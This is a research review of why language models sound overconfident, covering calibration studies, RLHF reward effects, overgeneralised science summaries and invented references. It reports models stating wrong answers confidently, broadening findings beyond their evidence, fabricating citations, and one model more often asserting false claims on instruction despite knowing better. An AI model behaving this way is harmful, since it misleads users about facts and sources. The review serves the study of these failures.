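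In the same study, models also answered the same trivia questions in different social settings. When the prompt cast the model as a citizen addressing a monarch, most models almost always stated how certain they were, often in both words and numbers. In a neutral setting, most used only words, only numbers, or neither. The wording must therefore depend on more than how likely the answer is to be right.

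### Tracing a confidence number to training texts

TracVC is the most direct attempt to connect a model's stated confidence with particular training texts. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) applied it to open models whose training data they could search. They asked each model 4,817 questions from five datasets, then asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that its answer was correct.

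For every question, a search engine retrieved two sets of ten training texts. The *content* set shared words with the question and the model's answer. The *confidence* set shared words with the request for a probability and with the number the model gave. For a question about who escaped from Alcatraz, a content text might be about the prison, while a confidence text might discuss probabilities in an unrelated survey.

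To estimate how much each text had influenced the confidence number, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between its gradient and that of the complete exchange (question, answer, request and number), much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with definitions and questions. They then compared the scores of every content text and every confidence text for the same question:

ratio = (pairs where the content text scores higher) / (pairs where the confidence text scores higher)

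A ratio above 1 means that texts about the subject usually had more influence than texts that are only about confidence. For a ratio of r, texts about the subject had more influence in r / (1 + r) of the pairs, excluding ties. The last column of the table shows this share.

| Model | Pretraining texts | Post-training texts | Both | Pairs won by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
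| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may have learned to imitate confident wording without learning when confidence is justified. The result doesn't hold for the two smaller models, and none of the differences is very large. For pretraining texts alone, which are closest to web text, content wins about 53% of pairs in both 7B models and 43% in the 13B model. Most of OLMo2-7B's high overall ratio comes from its post-training data.

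The result also depends on how one summarises the scores. In more than half the cases, the most influential text for OLMo-7B was a confidence text from pretraining, even though content texts won more pairs overall. For OLMo2-13B, content texts had the higher average score despite winning fewer pairs.

There are several reasons not to rely heavily on the ratios. The search matches words, so it can miss a relevant text that uses different vocabulary and retrieve an irrelevant one that contains "confidence". It covers only 20 texts per question from each body of training data, and some texts could belong in both sets. Similarity between gradients is a noisy estimate of influence and sometimes doesn't predict what happens when researchers retrain a model without a text.

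Xia and colleagues also left the confidence number out of the calculation, and the overall ratios barely changed, at 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it raises a doubt about what the method measures. If the ratio is about the same with or without the model's number, it can't help explain much about why the model gave 0.9 and not 0.5.

TracVC also doesn't test claim-only text, because it counts a content text the same way whether it is a teaser or a full report with data. Researchers could adapt the method by sorting the content texts by whether they include evidence, then checking whether models state higher confidence when the most influential texts lack it.

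### An internal evaluation of the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found, mainly in experiments on Google's Gemma 3 27B, that a model's numerical confidence ratings depend on an evaluation of the particular answer. The ratings should have little to do with that answer if the model only imitated confident language. The model seems to form the evaluation just after it finishes answering, before it is asked for a rating.

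The evidence comes from changing the model's internal activity at particular positions in the text. Replacing the activity at the line break immediately after a high-confidence answer with activity from a low-confidence case lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swapping activity between two high-confidence cases did not have this effect. Changes at the next position had no effect.

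The researchers also blocked information from reaching the position where the model states its confidence. Blocking direct information from the question and answer made no more difference than a control. With a short prompt, blocking information from the line break changed the confidence rating in about 21% of cases, twice as often as the control. This suggests that the model retrieves an evaluation it has already made, which the researchers describe as the main way it produces the rating, but not the only one.

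The evaluation contains more than the probability of the words in the answer. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. Results were similar for other question sets and for two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, so the finding is less likely to be specific to Gemma.

Confidence also affects what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. Stated confidence helped predict when each model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities the model gave to the options. Shifting Gemma's internal activity from low towards high confidence cut its rate of declining from 66.5% to 7.0%. But stated confidence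 was worse than the models' probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

These findings are compatible with TracVC, because a model could evaluate its answer internally and still learn from text how to express the result. Suppose its evaluation puts one answer at 80% and another at 50%. If most confidence ratings in its training text are high, it might report 95% for the first and 90% for the second, keeping the order from its evaluation but using high numbers like those in the text.

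Neither line of research tests this account directly. The Gemma experiments don't trace the evaluation to its origins in training, and TracVC doesn't examine the model's internal activity as it answers. They also used different models, so OLMo2-13B might rely less on an internal evaluation than Gemma does. Both measured ratings given on request, so they don't show why a model states an answer plainly when nobody has asked how sure it is.

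### What post-training rewards

The main alternative to web text as an explanation for a model's confident wording is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In this stage of post-training, raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike answers that express doubt, the assistant will learn to avoid expressing it.

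Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models before and after RLHF, using prompts that mostly asked for expressions of certainty or doubt. The base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the models trained with RLHF did the opposite. A GPT-3 model that had been through instruction training but not RLHF still expressed doubt more often. These results are evidence against the idea that web text alone makes models say "I'm certain".

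The study also used an open reward model to score answers about capital cities. Plain statements, which match the style of claim-only text, averaged 4.03, well above answers with explicit markers of certainty (0.82) or uncertainty (−1.86).

In the preference datasets behind that reward model, the bias was much smaller and was against expressions of doubt. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% compared with 2.72%), so raters did not favour explicit certainty. Hedged answers are wrong more often, so raters may have rejected some of them for being wrong rather than for hedging.

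*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs of responses that differed only in the attached confidence score, which was either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even when raters had rejected the answer. In a separate comparison, two models gave a fairly wide range of confidence scores before preference training and mostly high ones afterwards.

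The researchers then changed the reward to see whether that would change the model. One of their methods first scores the answer without its confidence, then adjusts the score:

reward = r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5)

Here, r is the score for the answer alone, a is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward. If it scores one point below average, stating 0.9 subtracts 0.8, while stating 0.2 adds 0.6. The model therefore gains from high confidence only when its answer scores above the recent average.

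This method and a related one both reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy compared with ordinary RLHF. All the versions started from the same pretrained models, so the difference must come from the reward. This is the strongest causal evidence on where stated confidence comes from, although it covers two fairly small models and the confidence numbers they gave when asked.

Instruction examples may also contribute. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* counted markers in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets and found more strengtheners than weakeners in every dataset except Tülu 3. In three of the four, however, most markers were neutral or ambiguous. The count also does little to explain plain assertions, which contain no markers.

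### Summaries that overstate the science

A model can also overstate a finding by making it broader, even if it keeps a cautious word such as "suggests". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for three kinds of broadening: dropping the limits on who took part, changing a past result into a present-tense fact, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

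One study reported that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving particular treatments. In Llama 3.3's summary, this finding became the claim that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary leaves out the comparison, the duration and the other treatments, so a reader lacks the details needed to judge the claim. If the summary appeared on a website, a later model could be trained on the claim without those details.

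The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. Twenty percent of the original abstracts contained one.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
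| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Setting the randomness of a model's output to zero lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Summaries from the Claude versions tested did not differ significantly from the original texts in how broad their conclusions were.

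Peters and Chin-Yee also took 100 full medical articles and compared summaries by GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with ones experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The gap might be smaller if the human summaries came from university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate than those experts.

The study suggests both training text and RLHF as possible causes, and its figures give some support to each. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 had broad conclusions. Twenty of those were medical, so the other 88 were among the 100 abstracts from general science journals. For the four older models tested on both groups, the same subtraction gives 83 to 91 general science summaries with broad conclusions, close to the originals. Three of those models broadened the medical abstracts considerably. They may have applied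 the looser style of general science to medicine, where the wording is more cautious, although the general science figure also had little room to rise.

Commercial developers probably draw on many of the same web pages, so differences between their models suggest that web text is not the whole cause. Claude 2 hardly changed the number of broad conclusions, while Llama 3.3 more than quadrupled it. Developers disclose too little about their data to separate the effect of web text from the effect of their other choices. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that developers may train models to trust scientific sources to limit misinformation, which could make the models too ready to accept broad scientific claims.

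A broader conclusion can be correct. When asked in that study to judge general scientific claims, DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing related findings or scientific consensus. If a summary of one trial says a drug works, it may be accurate because ten other trials agree. It is still a poor summary of that trial, because the reader can't tell which part of the conclusion the trial supports.

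### How much of the style comes from web text

The evidence doesn't support a single percentage for how much of a model's confident wording comes from web text, and the share probably differs for each form of confidence. Web text is a weak explanation for explicit certainty, because base models use hedges more often than expressions of certainty when asked for confidence markers, and this reverses only after RLHF. When a model is asked to state its confidence as a number, training text may influence which values it tends to use, but the reward experiments show that post-training pushes those values up.

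Plain assertion is the kind of confident wording that web text explains best. Most sentences in news, encyclopedias and product pages don't mark how certain they are, and a base model that predicts such text well will write most of its sentences the same way. Post-training then gives this style the highest reward, so it doesn't push the model away from it. But pages that leave out their evidence can explain only part of the habit, because well-supported pages are also full of plain sentences.

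Researchers could measure how much web text contributes to unhedged wording by giving a base model and the assistant built from it the same questions, including many that both get wrong. They would present each question as the start of a news story, a forum reply and an encyclopedia entry, and count how often each model stated a wrong answer without a hedge. If the base model did so as often as the assistant, post-training would not be needed to explain the unhedged wording. The studies of base models so far don't provide this figure because they counted markers in responses to prompts that mostly asked for them.

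Web text and post-training are also not fully separate sources of confident wording. OpenHermes 2.5, one of the instruction datasets in which strengtheners outnumber weakeners, also helped train the DCLM-fasttext quality filter. If that filter favours web pages with the assertive vocabulary of chatbot answers, some of the confidence that a base model learns from the web is there because developers selected pages that sound like an assistant.

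## Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy

Confident wording misleads readers only if the answers are wrong more often than the wording suggests. Most of the evidence suggests that claim-only text doesn't cause this kind of miscalibration. Models that have only been through pretraining are often well calibrated, even though they learned from web text that includes teasers and product pages, and post-training usually makes their calibration worse. Web text better explains a narrower problem, confident mistakes on questions where many pages repeat the same false answer.

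### Calculating calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by group size. The table shows the calculation for 100 invented answers.

| Confidence group | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 13 (65%) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
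| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 40 (80%) | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.12. The model's average confidence was 84% and it got 74 answers right, a difference of 0.10. ECE is higher because the model was slightly underconfident in the first group, and that gap is added to the total instead of canceling some of the overconfidence in the other groups.

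A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence isn't useful. If it gives 74% confidence to every answer and gets 74% of them right, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

A low average error can also hide severe overconfidence on a small set of questions. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 answers. It gets 855 of 950 ordinary questions right, which is exactly 90%, but only 5 of 50 questions about popular misconceptions. Its ECE is 0.04 for the whole test but 0.8 for the misconceptions alone.

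### Where the confidence figure comes from

On a multiple-choice test, the probability a model gives its chosen option can serve as its confidence. This doesn't work for open questions, because the same answer can be worded in ways that begin with different tokens, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris."

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure a model's confidence in the meaning of a whole answer. They ask the model the same question 50 times, group the answers by meaning, and take the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 answers name Nouakchott as the capital of Mauritania, its confidence in that answer is 70%. They call a model *semantically calibrated* if it is right on about 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other levels.

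When someone asks a model how sure it is, the number it writes may be different again. The same model might write "0.95" after answering "Nouakchott".

A base model could state all 50 answers without hedging, with 35 naming Nouakchott and 15 naming other cities, and still be semantically calibrated. Its uncertainty would show only in how much the answers vary, which a user who asks once would not see. Claim-only text could therefore teach a model to sound certain without affecting this kind of calibration.

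*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that researchers shouldn't judge a model's output probabilities as statements of confidence. Suppose a model has good reason to put 60% on one answer and 40% on another. If it picks between them with those probabilities, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always gives the likelier answer, it will be right 60% of the time. But then all 50 of its sampled answers will agree, so its semantic confidence will be 100% and it will look badly overconfident, even if it writes "60%" when asked how confident it is.

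Post-training that rewards correct answers pushes a model towards this second strategy. On this view, some of the damage post-training does to calibration is a side effect of making the model more accurate. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which stated probabilities were better calibrated than output probabilities. This is compatible with Kumaran, Daw and colleagues' finding that stated confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because confidence can be well calibrated and still separate them poorly.

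### Early results on base models

The first results were poor. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, 2020) tested whether the probabilities that T5, BART and GPT-2 gave their answers matched their accuracy on question-answering tasks, and concluded that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later a larger model did much better. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) gave a 52-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions from the BIG-bench collection, with one proposed answer at a time, and asked whether the answer was true or false. Half of the proposed answers were correct. The probability the model gave to "True" matched the proportion of correct answers quite well. The format made a difference, and a "none of the above" option seemed to confuse the models. Nakkiran and colleagues also cite OpenAI's 2023 report on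 GPT-4 as evidence that base models' next-token probabilities are typically calibrated.

Versions of the 2022 models that had been through RLHF appeared very poorly calibrated. But a single adjustment largely fixed this on three tests. The researchers raised the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's probabilities less extreme, to 2.5. For an option with probability p, temperature T changes the probability to

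new probability = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum covers all the options. With two options and T at 2.5, a probability of 95% becomes 76% and one of 60% becomes 54%. The adjustment lowers both but keeps them in the same order. That it worked so well suggests that RLHF had mostly stretched the scale, and that the models could still tell which of their answers were safer. If models had learned from the web to be as sure of weak claims as of strong ones, changing the scale would not have helped much.

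### Why pretraining tends to calibrate answers

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest why a model that only learns to predict tokens should be calibrated over meanings. A base model that is right on 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70% could reduce its loss by giving slightly less probability to every wording of its most likely answer. If we score only whether that answer is correct, lowering the confidence to 60% reduces the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining is designed to make improvements like this, so a well-trained base model should have few left to make.

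A model is provably calibrated perfectly in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss. The rest of the explanation is less certain, because it assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn, which is plausible but unproved. The model must also be able to predict, before it writes the first word, roughly how often it will end up giving each answer, because the direction of the adjustment depends on those frequencies.

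They tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. Two of the question sets were mathematical. The others were TriviaQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA contains factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A model with low accuracy can be well calibrated if its answers vary widely when it is guessing.

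The SimpleQA result is especially difficult to reconcile with the claim-only hypothesis. The base models were not overconfident on hard factual questions, but they should have been if flat assertions about obscure subjects taught a model to settle on one guess and repeat it.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. In the clearest comparison, the base Mistral 7B model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than a version that was fine-tuned and then given preference training with DPO. Fine-tuning on examples used the same kind of loss as pretraining, but DPO rewards preferred answers over rejected ones, so the theory gives no reason to expect the model to be calibrated afterward.

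Written step-by-step reasoning caused a different problem by making base models *under*confident on mathematics questions. On school-level questions, their most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts often gave other answers. The theory predicts poor calibration here because a model can't determine its final answer before it has done the working. In a further test, the researchers trained a small add-on to Qwen 2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each answer. Calibration was better where that prediction was easier to learn.

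None of these results come from comparing models trained on different web text. A corpus with more evidence might improve calibration further, but when the error is already small there is little left to gain. The findings also apply to models whose training stopped before they began to do worse on unseen text. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is why language models are more reliably calibrated than image classifiers, which developers often train beyond that point. Too much training on too few examples might also explain why Zhu and colleagues' small Llama 2 model became so badly calibrated after fine-tuning on bare answers, though neither study tested this.

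### Questions on which the web repeats a mistake

A calibrated model can still be confidently wrong. If 90% of web pages agree on the answer to each of ten questions, and the majority is right about nine of them, a model that gives the majority answer with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated over the ten. The question it gets wrong is the one about the supplement from the earlier example, which ninety pages recommend and ten trial reports contradict.

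A model's confidence can be misleading when the questions that most pages get wrong are concentrated in certain subjects. If most pages are usually right about geography but often wrong about supplements, the same 90% confidence will be justified on the first subject and unjustified on the second. A test that averages over both might not reveal the difference.

Nakkiran and colleagues expect their calibration result to fail on questions about common misconceptions. They name TruthfulQA, a set of such questions, as one where poor calibration would be consistent with their theory. Their argument requires test questions that resemble a reasonable sample of the training text, and a set built around human error doesn't. They didn't test on TruthfulQA, so their four question sets leave out the kind of question on which repeated web claims are most likely to do harm.

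TruthfulQA has become a weak guide to this problem. It rewards models that simply say "no" more often, and its questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models could have trained on them. A score for truthful answers also doesn't measure confidence. A model that repeats a misconception in 26 of 50 attempts is much less confident in it than one that repeats it in all 50, but a test that takes each model's most common answer would mark both wrong.

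Claim-only text could make the problem worse by hiding how many independent sources there are. Suppose press releases in some field are wrong 20% of the time, and hundreds of web pages rewrite each one and none contradicts it. A model that learns from those pages might be almost 100% confident in every claim but right about only 80% of them, which is an expected calibration error of about 0.2. If the pages leave out their evidence, a model has little to distinguish ninety reports with their own measurements from ninety rewrites of one press release, which together amount to only one check on the claim. Removing duplicates helps only when the wording is similar enough for software to recognise the copies.

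Calibration tests rarely include claims like these. They often use mathematics problems, which have definite answers, and trivia questions, whose answers are usually easy to look up. A model that is well calibrated on such tests may still be poorly calibrated on claims about skincare products.

### How often a fact appears

Models have difficulty with rare facts because little text states them, not because a lot of text agrees on something false. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares how often facts appear in the training text with how often a model recalls them correctly, at ten points during pretraining. The model was more likely to recall common facts correctly, and the relationship was roughly linear and formed early.

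That finding is about accuracy, and it becomes a calibration problem only if confidence doesn't fall along with accuracy. A model that gets 30% of rare facts and 90% of common ones right is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is 30% on the rare facts and 90% on the common ones. The SimpleQA results suggest that base models' confidence does fall on facts they don't know well. The Kalai bounds described earlier also imply that a calibrated model will make mistakes about facts that appear only once, so an error on an obscure fact doesn't by itself show overconfidence.

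A claim can be common because many researchers have confirmed it or because many shops repeat it, and counting how often it appears doesn't distinguish the two. The same study found that answers were more consistent between languages that share a script, and less consistent for languages with their own script, such as Japanese. A model may therefore seem confident about a fact in English but give a different answer in Japanese. Asking the same question in several languages could reveal some uncertainty that asking it 50 times in English would miss.

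*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* fine-tuned models on invented biographies in which a few facts were common and most were rare, and could change how unequal the distribution was. A similar set-up could separate the effect of how often a claim appears from the effect of how many sources agree on it. One variant could keep the number of biographies of each person constant and change how many of them agree. Another could make the majority wrong. If confidence followed the majority in both cases and accuracy didn't, the results would show how repetition creates a calibration error, without researchers having to guess what a web corpus contains.

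### How current models do

Developers and testers mostly report how often current models make mistakes and how often they *abstain*, or decline to answer. Neither figure measures calibration directly.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. It gives a model nothing for abstaining and subtracts for wrong answers:

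net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, has the highest net score, 67. It gets 79% of the questions right, which means it gets about 12% wrong and gives a partial answer or none on the other 9%.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

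When Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one about 57% of the time (12 out of 21). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, at 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining almost everything it is unsure about, even if it answers few questions correctly.

A high rate doesn't prove overconfidence either. If a model has probability p of being right, answering gains it p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average, so it should answer whenever p is above 50%. Excluding partial answers, about 87% of Fable 5.2's answers were right. If its average confidence in them was also 87%, and its confidence matched its accuracy at every level, then it was perfectly calibrated and was answering because the expected gain was positive. The published figures don't include its confidence,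 so we can't tell.

Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the original questions and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, according to Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1 got 67% right, and therefore about 24% wrong. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Fable 5.2's higher figures are unlikely to come from an easier test.

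More knowledge and more caution can both raise the net score, but newer models aren't always more cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that test its memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model, often declined to answer questions about rare facts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives its results on questions in 12 languages, drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the test's creators collected them. The model answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions, got 12.1% wrong, and got about a third right, so when it did answer, it was right roughly 73% of the time. The notes call this "well-calibrated", but the figures show only that the model was cautious, because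 calibration also depends on how confident it was in the answers it gave.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests more directly for repeated mistakes. OpenAI took conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model and checked whether a new model made any error and whether it made the same one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported mistake. The test doesn't measure how confident the models were. A mistake that recurs across models might come from text that both trained on, so it would be useful to sort the repeated errors by how often they appear on the web.

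### What training for calibration can fix

Training can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *Position* (2026), which calls for training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, counts calibration as part of this. It proposes asking a model, before it tries a question, how likely it is to answer correctly. The paper notes that reinforcement learning can otherwise make calibration worse.

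A simple penalty shows why the choice of reward matters so much. Let q be the model's stated confidence, and let c be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is

(q − c)²

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its stated confidence is scored with a squared-error penalty. The average penalty is 0.24 if the stated confidence is 60%, 0.33 if it is 90%, and 0.40 if it is 100%. The penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the model's actual chance of being right. If training rewards only correct answers, reporting 60% instead of 100% earns no extra reward, and if raters prefer certainty, it earns less.

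Leng and colleagues tested adjusted rewards, and Kang and colleagues attached "I don't know" answers to unfamiliar questions. Their results are evidence that changes to training can help match a model's confidence to its accuracy, at least in fairly small models.

Such training requires someone to supply the correct answers because, as *Position* points out, a model can't work out from its own answers alone whether they are correct. A program can check answers in mathematics, but the answer key for a question about a supplement may come from the same claim-only web pages that misled the model in pretraining. The model would then learn to predict whether its answer agrees with those pages, and its measured calibration error would be small even though it was confidently wrong about the supplement.

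### Telling the causes apart

Overconfidence that appears on every subject only after preference training is consistent with a post-training cause, especially if raising the temperature largely removes it. A habit of guessing when the model could abstain also fits that cause, since two Claude models from the same generation differ in how often they guess. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 more often follows instructions to assert low-harm false claims even when it has the correct information. Missing evidence on the web does not explain this well.

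A false answer is more likely to come from the training corpus if a base model gives it in most attempts, and if this happens more often on questions where more pages repeat the false answer. Wrong guesses about facts that appear only once or twice are harder to attribute to one cause. The rarity of those facts in the corpus explains why the model didn't learn them, but post-training strongly affects whether it guesses or expresses uncertainty.

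The most useful comparison would test a base model and the assistant built from it on both ordinary questions and misconceptions. Researchers should choose the misconceptions by counting false statements in an open training corpus, because choosing questions that models had already got wrong would partly build overconfidence into the test. If confidence is measured by how much a model's repeated answers agree, each cause on its own would produce a different pattern of calibration error.

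| Model and questions | If only web text is to blame | If only post-training is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary questions | Small | Small |
| Base model, misconceptions | Large | Small |
| Assistant, ordinary questions | Small | Large |
| Assistant, misconceptions | Large | Large |

Results for the second and third rows would distinguish between the two explanations, and large errors in both would mean both causes contribute. Published results already fill in the first row and, for many assistants, the third, but the second is still missing.

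A large error in the second row would point to repeated false claims as a cause, but it wouldn't show that the missing evidence mattered. Showing that would require the direct test proposed at the start, which compares models trained on the same pages with and without their evidence. If both models gave the false answers with equal confidence, repetition alone would explain the error.

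## How models cite, and what they cite

A chatbot can write a reference from memory, using only what it learned in training, or it can search the web and cite the pages it finds. To cite from memory, it must have learned which source goes with which claim. When it searches, a tool supplies the sources, so training can affect only which pages the chatbot relies on and how it reports them.

### The form of a reference without its source

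References follow such a regular pattern that a model can write a convincing one for a paper that doesn't exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 invented citations in papers at the AI conference NeurIPS. One is for an article about avatars in virtual environments and includes two authors ("John Smith and Jane Doe"), a real journal, a volume, an issue, a page range and a year, but the journal never published the article.

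Next-token training teaches the format of citations much more thoroughly than their content. Every reference list shows a journal name after a title and a volume number after the journal. The connection between a particular claim and a particular paper may appear in only a few documents, and page numbers are arbitrary. Text extraction makes the imbalance worse when it drops hyperlinks from web pages and leaves phrases such as "according to a Finnish study". A model that has learned the format but not the paper can still put a likely name or number in each position.

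Models' mistakes fit this explanation. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models without web search. When a reference identified a real paper, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the list of authors was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and invented the others. This may be because ordinary text refers to a paper by its first author and year, as in "Smith et al. (2021)", so that name appears far more often in training data than the rest. Some references combined parts of different papers, such as the exact title of a cardiovascular study and the database number of an orthodontics paper.

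Models also invent more references for years and subjects that the training text covers less. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of invented references rose with the publication year that the model gave, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. Few documents cite a very recent paper, and none in the training data cite a paper published after the data was collected. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a similar result by subject, with GPT-4o inventing 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. These patterns suggest that rarity matters, but a paper can be rare in the training data even if extraction has kept every link.

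### How often models invent references

Early chatbots often invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Other tests from that period found different rates for the same models, because the rate depends on the subject and the prompt. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) cites one in which error rates fell from over 70% with GPT-3 to under 50% with more advanced models.

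Topaz and colleagues provide more recent figures, for models released up to May 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply the missing reference, including its title, authors, journal, year and identifier. They then searched four databases for every title. Across all the models, 55.4% of responses gave a paper that doesn't appear to exist. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

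Naming a real paper and describing it correctly were different skills. The table lists a paper as real if it has at least one identifier that leads to it.

| Model | Real paper, share of responses | Authors right, share of real papers | Every detail right, share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
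| All 26 models | 30.9% | 51.7% | 14.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, in 10.2% of its responses, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1%. It invented the reference in 21.3% of the responses that gave one.

The test may be harder than ordinary use. For 50 of the 69 passages, the researchers had removed a made-up reference that had got into print, so there may have been no real paper that fitted well. But the test is lenient in one way, because it didn't check whether the real papers supported the passages.

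The researchers also used those 50 passages to check whether models copy fake references from the web. The models rarely did. The titles they invented had little in common with the published fakes (average similarity 0.34, where 1 is identical), and the identifiers almost never matched. This suggests that models mostly make up new references instead of repeating old ones, although some of the fakes may have appeared too late to be in the training data.

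### Invented references in published papers

Many invented references now reach the scientific literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Some real references match nothing in a database because they contain typing errors or cite obscure sources, so the researchers used the rate of unmatched references before chatbots as a baseline and attributed the increase since then to AI. If 1.0% of references had no match before and 1.4% have none now, they would count 0.4% of references as invented.

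By August 2025 the increase was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, a biology preprint archive, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers. It was 1.91% in the social science archive SSRN. The researchers estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The researchers also followed bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review.

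An audit in The Lancet by Topaz's group found 4,046 invented references in just over three years, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. That is far fewer than Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 8,140 in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the audit found an invented reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

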